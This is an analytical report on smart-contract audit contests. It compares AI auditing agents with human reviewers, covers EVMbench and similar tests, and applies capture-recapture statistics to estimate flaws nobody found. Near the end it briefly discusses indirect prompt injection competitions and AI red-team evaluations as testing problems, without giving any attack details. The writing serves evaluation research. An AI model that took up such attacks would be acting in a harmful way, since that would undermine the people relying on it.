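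Of the agent's 37 invalid submissions, 21 misjudged whom the system was supposed to trust or what the contest covered. Kamba and Sannai therefore made a new version that writes down whom the system trusts before it starts looking for flaws. They ran it on six of the programs after the contest, and it found 3 of the 11 known flaws rated Low or higher, including 2 of the 3 rated High. By their calculation, this beat 49 of 51 human contestants.

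This comparison is too generous to the agent. Kamba and Sannai redesigned it after studying what it had missed in that same contest, while the human contestants worked without the answers. The abstract also calls the 11 flaws "high-impact", although some were rated Low. The first version's record is a fairer comparison, and it doesn't support replacing anyone who finds serious flaws. LucidScan's record does support that, but it comes from a different contest on a different kind of code.

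### Old contest findings as an exam

Two contests are a small sample, but agents have now attempted many more past contests. *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) announced a test that OpenAI built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. The test used 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly contests, and later studies used a version with 120 flaws. In the detection part, an agent reads the code and writes a report, and a language model counts how many of the known flaws the report identifies.

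Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the best detection score in the original tests was 45.6%. They tried more combinations of models and software in early March 2026, and the best scored 47.5%. Gao and colleagues then tested the leading models available at the end of May. They ran each model once on its own and once with access to 83 "skills", which are folders of auditing instructions, published online, that an agent can open when they seem relevant. They also added up the prize money that the original reviewers had won for the flaws each agent found.

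| Model | Flaws found alone | Share of prize money | Flaws found with skills | Share of prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 of 120 (66%) | 50% | 97 of 120 (81%) | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 (52%) | 26% | 64 (53%) | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 (39%) | 18% | 50 (42%) | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (30%) | 3% | 41 (34%) | 2% |

The best score therefore rose from under half to four-fifths in about three months. Only GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened one, so it probably found the two extra flaws in its second run by chance. GPT-5.5's gain of 18 flaws is much too large to be chance, but some of it may come from hints, since 12 of the 83 skills contained case studies or collections of past incidents, which could include flaws from the test itself.

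Every model in the table earned a smaller share of the prize money than the share of flaws it found, so the agents seem to have done better on flaws that paid less. All the flaws in EVMbench are serious, so the lower payouts would reflect small contests or flaws that many people had found. The inference about the agents is uncertain because a few valuable flaws account for much of the money. Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly doubled its share of the money while finding only three more flaws. But if the agents are weaker on flaws that few people find, their detection scores overstate how much of the crowd they could replace.

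The models may also have memorized some of the answers. Peng and colleagues point out that about 36 of the 40 sets of code came from contests that ended before August 2025, so the published reports could have been in the training data. To rule this out, they collected 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested was released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws behind these attacks, a higher score than any agent achieved on EVMbench in their study, so memorization can't explain all of the agents' success. The new cases may have been easier, though, since an attacker had already found and exploited each flaw.

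EVMbench also can't show that an agent does better than the human auditors whose findings make up its answer key. OpenAI says it can't reliably tell whether an agent's additional findings are mistakes or real flaws that everyone missed.

### Eight audits with the reports hidden

Dedaub, an audit firm, came closer to measuring this. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes how the firm had a range of AI agents audit the code from eight of its completed audits without seeing the reports. Dedaub's own auditors had found 61 serious bugs in that code: 8 Critical, 14 High and 39 Medium. A team of two to four people had spent 4 to 30 days on each project.

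Six of the projects were in Solidity, the most widely used language for smart contracts. In June 2026, the typical agent found 23% of the serious bugs in these six. About four months later, with newer models, it found 45%. The best purpose-built agent improved from 40% to 60%. All the agents together found 73%, but to get that result a sponsor would have to pay for every agent and check all their reports.

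Across the eight projects, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs. As in the contest LucidScan entered, they did better on the more serious ones, finding 17 of the 22 Criticals and Highs but only 15 of the 39 Mediums. Mansouri says the Mediums they missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification, much the same weakness Zellic described a year earlier.

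The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, 2 High and 14 Medium. Adding these to the original 61 makes 77. The auditors found 79% of them, and the agents as a group found 62%. The auditors were still ahead, but not by much, and each side found serious bugs that the other missed.

Dedaub sells audits, and Mansouri concludes that AI can't yet audit a contract alone. A bounty hunter needs to find only one serious bug in any project, but an auditor has to find as many as possible in a particular one. The experiment used old audits from before Dedaub's staff worked with AI, so it can't show how well people and agents work together. Dedaub ran each agent only once and reviewed only its ten most severe findings on each project. If matches with the hidden reports also had to come from those ten, no agent could have matched more than 10 of the 28 serious bugs in one of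 the other two projects.

Researchers disagree about how much of this progress comes from better models. Mansouri credits them with most of the gain since June, and Gao and colleagues found that the software around a model made little difference when the model stayed the same. Xue and colleagues, however, more than doubled the detection rate of their agent, Shuttle, without changing the model. These two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared general coding tools that approach an audit in much the same way, while Shuttle changed the steps of the audit itself. Such changes can be expensive to run, though. Dedaub's most elaborate system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single instruction to a leading model.

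### Cheap reports and expensive judging

Somebody also has to check what the agents report. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 working alone reported 274 findings, which identified 79 known flaws. That is about seven findings and two known flaws per audit. Some of the other findings may have been real flaws, but a judge would have to read them all to find out. If a hundred contestants each ran the same model and submitted everything it produced, the judge would receive about 700 reports, many about the same two flaws.

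Bug bounty platforms already have this problem. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) cites figures from two of them. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. HackenProof now sorts 70% of its submissions without a human and wants to reach 85% by the end of the year. The rise in volume doesn't show how many reports AI wrote or how many were wrong, but HackenProof probably wouldn't automate most of its sorting if people could keep up.

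zkSecurity, which sells audits and an AI auditing tool, describes the new reports as a mixture of valuable findings, duplicates and "AI slop". It says that closing a bounty programme to escape the noise is becoming the norm, and objects that this also shuts out reports of real flaws that every other check missed. It expects validation to become the bottleneck, and recommends faster AI sorting and perhaps some cost for submitting bad reports. Automatic sorting could go wrong as well, if software rejects an unusual but valid report that no person ever reads.

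Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* also warns that too many false alarms burn out engineering teams. Cantina sells AI together with expert judgement and access to a large community of researchers, so it benefits if customers think AI output needs human checking.

People can use agents without flooding contests with invalid reports. The judges accepted 93% of LucidScan's reports, and even SPECA did slightly better than the other contestants. In both cases, someone filtered or checked the output before submitting it. Many of the invalid reports probably come from people who skip this step, because it takes far more effort than running the agent and an invalid report often carries no penalty.

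### The 38 findings that the agent missed

LucidScan missed 38 of the 72 serious findings in its contest (2 of the 8 Highs and 36 of the 64 Mediums). A sponsor who had relied on it alone would have launched with those 38 flaws in the code. zkSecurity also reports that its AI auditors found real flaws in well-known cryptographic software but missed others that the firm discovered later.

The same contest also shows the limits of relying on any one participant, since none found more than six of the eight Highs. If the sponsor could have had only one, LucidScan would have been among the best choices, and it cost very little to run. It is much less clear that an agent should replace the whole crowd. The crowd cost $50,000 in prizes, or less than $700 for each High or Medium finding. Doing without it would have saved the sponsor little compared with what a single High flaw could cost after launch.

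Running several agents would help, but agents built on the same model tend to miss the same flaws. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents first to catch common mistakes, and human auditors to apply knowledge of the particular project and weed out false alarms. Contests already work much like this when they pay nothing for flaws that an automated tool has found. But beginners have less reason to enter once the easy rewards are gone.

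Agents can also give a small team abilities it would otherwise lack. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the audit firm Trail of Bits spent six months preparing to review Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for examining it. The firm had agents build the tools and a mathematical model of how Miden executes programs. This work uncovered a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds, and produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of the code were correct. A contest lasting two or three weeks leaves little time for such preparation.

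The sponsor in LucidScan's contest could have done without most of the crowd if the same few people found the other 38 flaws, but not if dozens of different people did. Xue and colleagues give the number of reporters for only one flaw, the high-severity one that 13 people found, so their results fit either possibility.

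## How many reviewers find which bugs

Code4rena's published reports name the reviewers credited with each serious flaw, so readers can check whether a few people found most of them in a contest. In 2024, Joran Honig of Consensys Diligence analysed about three years of these reports to learn how few of a contest's reviewers could have found everything the whole crowd found, and how much each additional reviewer contributed. Small teams performed well in this analysis, but much of that is because they were chosen with hindsight.

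### The smallest group that found everything

Honig's name for the smallest group of reviewers who together reported every finding is the coverage set. Suppose five reviewers enter a contest and find five flaws between them:

| Reviewer | Flaws reported |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2 |
| C | 3, 4 |
| D | 4, 5 |
| E | 1 |

No one found all five flaws, but A and D together did, so the coverage set has two members. Real contests have too many possible groups to check by hand, so Honig used an optimisation program to select the smallest group of reviewers who together made every finding.

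Honig found that the number of credited reviewers per contest rose by about 1.2 a month and almost doubled over the period, while the coverage set stayed about the same size. Honig called this a strong indication that the money could be spent more efficiently.

The growth figure is rough because it is the average of the month-to-month changes, which depends only on the first and last months. An unusual month at either end would distort it. Honig also tested whether each series keeps returning to a stable average. The size of the coverage set did (p = 0.035). The test was inconclusive for the number of credited reviewers (p = 0.22), which is compatible with growth but doesn't prove it.

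Even if both trends are real, extra reviewers can find new flaws without increasing the size of the coverage set. Without D, the other four reviewers in the example find flaws 1 to 4, and A and C are enough to cover them, so the coverage set has two members. Adding D gives the sponsor a fifth flaw, and the coverage set still has two members.

The coverage set also can't have more people than there are flaws, because each flaw needs only one finder. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,361 High findings in 352 Code4rena contests from April 2021 to October 2024, or just under four per contest. So an average of four people per contest would have been enough to cover the High findings, even if each one had a different finder and the crowd had been ten times as large.

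A small coverage set can appear even when all reviewers are equally skilled. Suppose 100 reviewers each have a 5% chance of finding each of ten flaws. Together they will almost certainly find all ten, and a group of at most ten reviewers, picked afterwards, will account for every flaw. Ten reviewers hired beforehand would find only about four. The members of the coverage set would look like experts only because they were lucky, and a second contest would produce a different set.

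### Adding the most skilled reviewers first

Nobody can pick a coverage set in advance, so Honig also tried choosing reviewers by skill. Honig used TrueSkill, a rating system developed for video games. Each contest counted as a match, and reviewers were rated by how well they placed. Each High finding earned nine points, each Medium three and anything lower one. For each contest, Honig started with the highest-rated reviewer, added the others one at a time, and calculated the group's share of the contest's points after each addition. Each flaw counted once, no matter how many reviewers in the group had reported it.

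On average, the share rose steeply at first and then flattened out. It flattened later in contests with more credited reviewers. Honig left the reason for a future study, but larger contests probably tend to cover more code with more flaws. Starting with the lowest-rated reviewers was less efficient.

Honig also ran the calculation in reverse, removing the best reviewers first. The first few removals caused the largest losses, but the remaining reviewers still accounted for what Honig called "a decent bit of value". Honig concluded that Code4rena's crowds were larger than the most efficient size, but that its basic assumption of "more people -> more findings" was accurate enough.

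The flattening curve shows findings as a share of what the whole crowd found, not of all the flaws in the code, so a sponsor can't rely on it to decide when to stop adding people. Suppose the code contains 30 flaws, the whole crowd finds 20, and the ten best reviewers find 18 of those. The curve reaches 90% after ten people, although they have found only 60% of the flaws. It reaches 100% with the last reviewer, as it must in every contest, although ten flaws are still in the code. The curve would look the same even if a crowd twice the size would have found those ten.

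The reverse calculation has a similar problem. Honig found no sign that the value of the remaining crowd levelled off once the top reviewers were gone (p = 0.92), and took this as evidence that less skilled reviewers keep adding value. But the curve has to fall to zero in every contest, because no findings are left once everyone has been removed. It would have kept falling whether the less skilled reviewers contributed a lot or a little.

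The ratings also rely on hindsight, because Honig calculated them from the same contests they were used to analyse. If an unknown reviewer enters one contest and finds three Highs that hardly anyone else finds, their rating rises and they move towards the front of the queue for that same contest. A fair test would rate reviewers only on earlier contests and then check what they found in the next one. On the other hand, Honig had done little to tune the rating system and thought a better one might pick out stronger reviewers. These two errors work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger.

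Honig's data also leave out everyone who was credited with nothing, about nine in ten people in the contest that advertised 573 participants. Tong describes a contest that claimed 601 participants, of whom only about 50 scored more than one point. The tenth person on Honig's curve is the tenth-best of those who found something. A sponsor who can't identify such people in advance might have to attract a hundred participants to get ten of them.

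The average curve also doesn't give a crowd size that suits any particular contest. Honig points out that the average doesn't distinguish between a 40th reviewer who is last in one contest and a 40th reviewer who is only halfway down the list in another.

The analysis shows that findings are spread very unevenly among the people who make them. Honig warned that anyone who took this to mean "we should stop running audit contests" had missed the point. The analysis didn't compare contests with private audits or bug bounties, and it couldn't show how a larger or smaller prize pool would have changed the results.

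### Findings that only one person makes

The top reviewers don't all find the same serious flaws, so a sponsor who relied on only one or two of them would probably miss some. For the ten highest-rated reviewers, Honig calculated how much of each contest's value came from their solo findings, which are flaws nobody else reported. On average, each reviewer contributed 8.9% of the value this way, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 10.8%. In a contest with 4 Highs and 20 Mediums, worth 96 points in all, 8.9% is roughly one solo High or three solo Mediums.

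This average probably overstates what a top reviewer will add. Honig skipped every contest in which the reviewer was credited with nothing, including any they entered without success. Selecting the top ten also favours people with solo findings, because a solo finding pays more than a shared one and so improves a reviewer's ranking.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. A reviewer who contributes 9% every time has the same average as one who contributes 45% in one contest out of five and nothing in the others. Honig showed that the average was significantly above zero, but a share can't be negative, so a single solo finding would have put it above zero. The size of the average is more useful. Even if the true figure is half as large, leading reviewers are not interchangeable, and a sponsor who gets one of them can still miss what another would have found.

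Honig's figure combines all severities. A sponsor would also want to know what share of Highs, and what share of Mediums, only one person reports. No platform or researcher appears to have published these shares for whole contests, although the data exist. 0237h's *code4rena-stats* describes a public data file that lists the severity of each Code4rena finding and the number of identical submissions. The project charts payouts, trends and participation, but its description doesn't give the share of findings that only one person reported.

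Sherlock does publish solo counts for individual reviewers, and three of its profiles differ widely:

| Reviewer | All-time rank | High findings | Solo Highs | Medium findings | Solo Mediums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x52 | 3 | 170 | 21 (12%) | 204 | 41 (20%) |
| Tenalia Audits | 96 | 78 | none shown | 121 | 1 (1%) |
| Al-Qa-qa | 126 | 32 | none shown | 46 | 4 (9%) |

Of the three Sherlock profiles, *0x52* ranks highest and has by far the most solo findings. The contrast with *Tenalia-Audits*, which belongs to a group of auditors, and *Al-Qa-qa* fits Honig's result that top reviewers find things others miss. In all three profiles, Mediums are more likely than Highs to be solo findings, possibly because Highs pay more and so more people look for them. But three profiles are not a representative sample, and the totals for 0x52 may include small private audits, where having no rivals makes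 a solo finding easier.

These percentages also can't stand in for the share of a contest's findings that only one person made. Counting by reviewer makes solo findings look rarer than they are, because a shared finding appears on the profile of everyone who reported it. Suppose a contest produces ten findings, five reported by one person each and five by ten people each. Half of the findings are solo, but the reviewers' profiles together contain 55 entries, of which only five (9%) are solo.

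### When everyone reviews the same code

Controlled experiments avoid some of the problems with contest records. The researchers plant the flaws themselves, so they know which ones everyone missed. They also know who took part, so they can count people who found nothing.

In *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (Sharma, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 29 developers had up to 25 minutes to review one of two short contracts, each with two planted flaws. The developers knew they were looking for security problems and could use any tools. Sixteen (55%) found at least one flaw, and eight (28%) found both.

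Reviewers in a later experiment did much worse. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), Andreina, Giesen and colleagues asked 35 developers to review three files of a contract for Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. The files totaled 320 lines and contained four important flaws. Only seven developers (20%) found any of them, and nobody found all four. Most had said they felt confident explaining and fixing such flaws. For example, 71% felt confident about missing signer checks, but only 11% found the one in the code.

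The formula from the start of this report gives the number of randomly chosen reviewers needed to find each flaw:

| Planted flaw | Study | Share who found it | Reviewers for an even chance | Reviewers for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code can call back in before a withdrawal is finished | Sharma and colleagues | 53% | 1 | 4 |
| Anyone can use a function meant for the owner | Sharma and colleagues | 43% | 2 | 6 |
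| The contract ignores a failed call to another contract | Sharma and colleagues | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| A number grows too large and wraps round to a small one | Sharma and colleagues | 29% | 3 | 9 |
| The contract doesn't check that the owner approved the transaction | Andreina and colleagues | 11% | 6 | 25 |
| Either of two number errors like the one above | Andreina and colleagues | 11% | 6 | 25 |
| The contract runs an outside program without checking which one | Andreina and colleagues | 6% | 12 | 51 |

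The instructions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Andreina and colleagues deliberately didn't mention security, and they added distractions such as badly chosen variable names. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions directly and found that asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, brought no significant further improvement.

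Everyone in an audit contest knows that they are looking for security flaws, so the detection rates in the Solana study are probably too low to apply to contests. But multiplying them by eight would overcorrect, raising 11% to 91%, far above any rate in the study by Sharma and colleagues, whose developers did know what they were looking for. Contest reviewers also have weeks, compared with minutes in both experiments, which should raise detection rates. But they face thousands of lines of code, and automated tools have often removed the easiest flaws already, which should lower the rates.

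The same people tend to find several flaws, and that pattern probably does carry over. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, eight of the 29 developers found both flaws. If finding one had no connection with finding the other, only about five would have. This estimate assumes that 15 developers reviewed one contract and 14 the other, which fits the published percentages. The numbers are small, but they point to differences in skill rather than luck.

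In the Solana study, one of the 35 developers found a flaw in each of the three files. If finding any flaw in a file had counted as covering it, that developer alone would have been the coverage set. But a sponsor hiring one of the 35 at random would have had less than a 3% chance of choosing that developer.

Knowing reviewers' experience would have helped the sponsor choose among them in one experiment but not in the other. In Sharma and colleagues' study, developers with at least two years' experience found 55% of the flaws, compared with 15% for those with less than one year. Andreina and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of flaws a developer found and either how long they had reviewed Solana contracts or how many they had reviewed. But only seven people found any flaws, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

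In an older experiment with ordinary web software, experience also didn't explain which reviewers did well, and neither did education. For *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, researchers hired 30 people to look for security flaws in a content management system, the kind of program that runs a website. The reviewers found few flaws overall, and their results varied widely. Nobody found all seven of the known flaws. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so dropping people for their false alarms could remove some of the best finders.

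False alarms were common in the Solana study as well. In the file with the missing approval check, four people found the real flaw and five reported one that didn't exist.

None of these experiments directly compared crowds of different sizes. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) offers some evidence from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, where reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at finding security issues. The study was observational, so the extra reviewers may not have caused the difference. Developers might call in more people for code they already suspect is risky. Going from two reviewers to three may also have a very different effect from going from 100 to 200.

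### The flaw that 13 of 896 people reported

The high-severity flaw that 13 reviewers reported in LucidScan's contest better illustrates the use of a large crowd. According to Xue and colleagues, an outsider could have used the flaw to take 14% to 34% of the value of a position in the pool within ten transactions.

If a sponsor had drawn one reviewer at random, the chance of getting one of the 13 would have been 13 in 896, or about 1.45%. The chance of missing them all falls with every draw:

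- after 48 draws it is (1 − 0.0145)^48, or just under 50%, so the sponsor has slightly better than an even chance of finding the flaw
- after 205 draws it is just under 5%, so the sponsor has a 95% chance of finding it

This calculation treats the 896 reviewers as a sample from a much larger population with the same mix of skills. If the sponsor had instead invited people from among the 896, with nobody invited twice, the numbers would be slightly lower, at 47 and 184. Either way, going from a 50% chance to a 95% chance takes roughly four times as many people. The reviewers don't need to be equally skilled, because random selection picks strong reviewers in proportion to their share of the population.

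These estimates depend on who counts as a reviewer. All 896 submitted something, but many may never have read the part of the code with the flaw. If only 300 did, each had a 4.3% chance of finding it, and 68 such readers would have been enough for a 95% chance that at least one did. In that case, a sponsor might gain more by getting more of the existing reviewers to read that part than by recruiting hundreds of new ones.

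The calculation also starts from a flaw that somebody found. If each reviewer had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, all 896 would miss it about 41% of the time, and it would then be missing from the contest's results.

These numbers apply to reviewers picked at random. Whether a small invited team would have found the flaw depends on how highly the 13 reviewers that found it ranked before the contest, but Xue and colleagues identify only one of them, their own system.

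## What overlap and clean results say about flaws nobody has found

The overlap between reviewers' findings in a contest can help estimate how many flaws everyone missed. If reviewers keep reporting the same flaws, there are probably few left to find, but if most flaws have only one reporter, there are probably many. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals they haven't caught.

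### Estimating a total from two searches

Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark them, let them go, and catch a second batch a week later. If a tenth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs. With n1 frogs in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

N = (n1 × n2) / m

In *The Undiscovered*, the security researcher Geer (2015) gives an example in which 41 frogs are marked and a second catch of 62 includes six marked ones. The formula gives an estimated population of about 424 frogs, and a standard correction for small samples lowers this to 377.

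Two reviewers can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so they presumably find about half of all flaws, and the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 that neither found.

When estimating the total number of bugs from overlap, it is easy to divide by the wrong number. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* gives an example in which the company's engineers find 40 bugs and outsiders find 20, with 4 in common. The outsiders found 10% of the engineers' bugs (4 of 40), so their 20 bugs imply a total of 200. The post instead divides 4 by the outsiders' 20, gets 20%, and arrives at a total of 100.

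The formula assumes that the number of flaws doesn't change between searches, that the searches are independent, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Audit contests satisfy the first assumption better than most software projects because the sponsor freezes the code. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate of the remaining flaws may be of little use if developers are quickly adding new ones.

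Even a perfect estimate covers only the kinds of flaw that people know how to look for. Microsoft points out that nobody could have counted cross-site request forgery bugs, a type of website flaw, before someone thought of the attack.

### A minimum for larger crowds

The statistician Anne Chao developed a formula that suits a large crowd better. It needs only two numbers: f1, the number of flaws that exactly one person found, and f2, the number that exactly two people found. The number of flaws that nobody found is then at least about

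f1² / (2 × f2)

If a contest produced 40 flaws with one reporter and 16 with two, the formula gives 1,600 / 32, or at least 50 unseen flaws.

If a flaw gets λ reports on average, from a large crowd in which each person has a small chance of finding it, the probability that nobody reports it is about e^−λ. The probability of exactly one report is about λ × e^−λ, and of exactly two, about λ² × e^−λ / 2. Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the formula recovers the number of unseen flaws if every flaw has the same λ. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true number is higher, so the formula gives a minimum.

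For serious flaws, both counts are easy to get from Code4rena's reports. The formula also doesn't require deciding who counts as a reviewer. The exact version multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of reviewers, but that barely changes it whether n is 58 or 573.

### Inspections with a known number of defects

Software engineers tried these methods on inspections long before audit contests existed. In an inspection, several people separately read a design or requirements document and list its defects. Eick and co-authors first applied capture-recapture to inspections in the early 1990s. They didn't know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak support, because people who have all missed the same defects will also find a low estimate plausible.

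Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the estimates on documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They used 25 sets of results from professionals who read these documents in two experiments from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight people read each document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible smaller team from these readers, estimated the number of defects from each team's results, and compared each estimate with the true number.

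With two or three inspectors, the estimates were much too low:

| What the method allows for | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between defects or inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommended the jackknife, the method in the bottom row. Allowing for differences in difficulty improved the estimates, while allowing for differences in skill added little. But the NASA inspectors were all experienced, and Briand and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for a mix of experts and beginners, which open contests attract.

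Chao's methods gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but occasionally far too high. One estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number. The version that allows for differences in difficulty also gives no answer when no defect has exactly two finders, because it would divide by zero. That happened in 20% of the simulated four-person inspections with fewer than 12 defects. Code4rena's contests produced just under four High findings on average, so estimating the unseen Highs in a single contest would often be impossible or depend on one or two flaws.

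Briand and colleagues tried to correct the estimates by scaling each one up by the typical error on the other documents, but this didn't help. Estimates that had been about right became too high, and the worst underestimates stayed too low.

A later study, *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, used requirements documents with naturally occurring defects from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. A much simpler method may be to ask inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero.

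### Software testing as species discovery

Small inspection teams produce little data for these formulas, but automated testing produces a great deal. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on millions of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path it takes through the program's code as a species. The number of paths that only one or two inputs have taken can then be used to estimate how many paths remain undiscovered, just as ecologists use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed.

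Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image-processing program:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by exactly two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |

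The shares come from Chao's formula. The chances in the last row come from the Good-Turing estimator, which divides the number of paths taken only once by the number of inputs tried. The fuzzer caused no crashes, so the Good-Turing figure is also an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next input will cause one. This ceiling applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate, and an attacker may be able to generate others.

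After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408. The data from the first 12 hours gave an estimate of about 6,370, which is 18% higher. Chao's formula is supposed to give a minimum, but chance variation in the counts can make its estimate too high. The formula also doesn't account for how this fuzzer changes its search based on what it has already found.

Böhme tested the methods on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate, with accuracy improving as the number of inputs grew. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that Böhme and other researchers later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk with fuzzers that adapt in this way. Researchers are still working out how far to trust the estimates, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum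 Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking them on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

Böhme also uses a formula from ecology to predict what further searching will find. It could in principle help a sponsor decide when to stop adding reviewers. If n reviewers have left an estimated U flaws unseen, then m more reviewers of the same kind should find about

U × [1 − (1 − f1 / (n × U + f1))^m]

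of them. Suppose the imaginary contest with 40 solo findings and 50 unseen flaws had 100 reviewers. The next reviewer would add 0.4 new flaws on average, and another hundred would add about 27. The sponsor could then compare the value of 27 more flaws with the cost of attracting a hundred more people.

Ecologists advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, and even shorter forecasts can fail. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. The fuzzer had run 83.3% by then because it had adapted its search. A human crowd could also find more than the formula predicts if somebody worked out a new kind of attack.

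### Why contests don't fit the formulas

When some flaws are harder to find than others, the simple two-reviewer estimate of the total is too low. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Two reviewers will find about 18 flaws each, with 13 in common, so the estimated total is about 25. Together they will have found 23, which leaves 17 unfound, nearly all of them hard, rather than the two that the estimate implies.

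Chao's formula handles such differences better, but it still can't account for flaws that nobody in the crowd could have found. Ten flaws that require knowledge no reviewer has would not change either count.

Geer describes a remedy from Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied design reviews at Bell Labs. The remedy is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each. But each group needs some flaws with more than one finder, which is least likely for the hardest flaws.

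Reviewers who share training and tools also make the estimate too low. They find and miss the same flaws, so their results overlap more than those of independent reviewers would. If thirty contestants run the same AI model, each flaw it finds may be reported thirty times, even though nobody has searched the rest of the code more thoroughly. Specialists make the estimate too high. If one reviewer looks only for arithmetic mistakes and another only for missing permission checks, their findings will barely overlap, and the formula will give a huge estimate of unseen flaws.

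Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, calls this kind of dependence the known weakness of capture-recapture and notes that every estimate requires an assumption the data can't test. A contest's results can't show whether two reviewers agree because there is little else to find or because they took the same course.

Payout rules also affect the overlap. Shared findings pay so little that some reviewers don't bother to report an obvious flaw. A flaw that fifty people noticed may then get only one or two reports and look hard to find. Two contests on identical code could therefore give different estimates just because they paid differently for duplicates.

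The judges' decisions about duplicates matter too. Small changes to the two counts make a large difference to Chao's minimum:

| Change to the imaginary contest | One reporter | Two reporters | Minimum unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| Judges split four shared findings into eight solo ones | 48 | 12 | 96 |
| Judges merge eight solo findings into four shared ones | 32 | 20 | 26 |
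| Five more obvious flaws get one report each | 45 | 16 | 63 |
| Five more obvious flaws get two reports each | 40 | 21 | 38 |

Minor findings are especially unreliable for estimating how many flaws remain unfound. Consensys Diligence considers it fairly trivial to come up with a non-critical issue that nobody else has reported, so including such issues would inflate the number of solo findings. Leaving them out makes the counts more meaningful but also much smaller, and a single contest may have too few serious findings to support an estimate.

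### Has anyone estimated the unseen flaws?

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for an audit contest or an AI red-team competition. Honig's analysis of Code4rena counted only the flaws that somebody had found. In 2015, Geer knew of no one who had used the method to estimate the number of undiscovered security flaws in a product, and he suggested starting with three or more independent security tests of the same target. An audit contest provides far more than three searches, although they may not be fully independent.

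The closest work uses AI models to do the searching. Theodoro cites a study that used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a security audit by a language model was, treating each way of examining the code as one catch. Another study used the method to estimate the number of labelling errors from the verdicts of several language models. Its ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

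AI red-team competitions have the more basic problem of deciding when two people have found the same thing. If only attacks with identical wording count as duplicates, as in the indirect prompt injection competition, almost every attack will have been found by only one person, and Chao's formula will give an enormous estimate of unseen weaknesses. Grouping attacks by the forbidden behaviour would cause the reverse problem, since the organisers wrote the list of behaviours and already know its length.

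### What 520 harmless answers prove

Overlap between testers' findings can't help estimate how many flaws remain when nobody finds any. In 29% of Immunefi's contests, nobody found a serious flaw, and AI developers regularly report tests in which a model gave no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a clean result should change somebody's mind.

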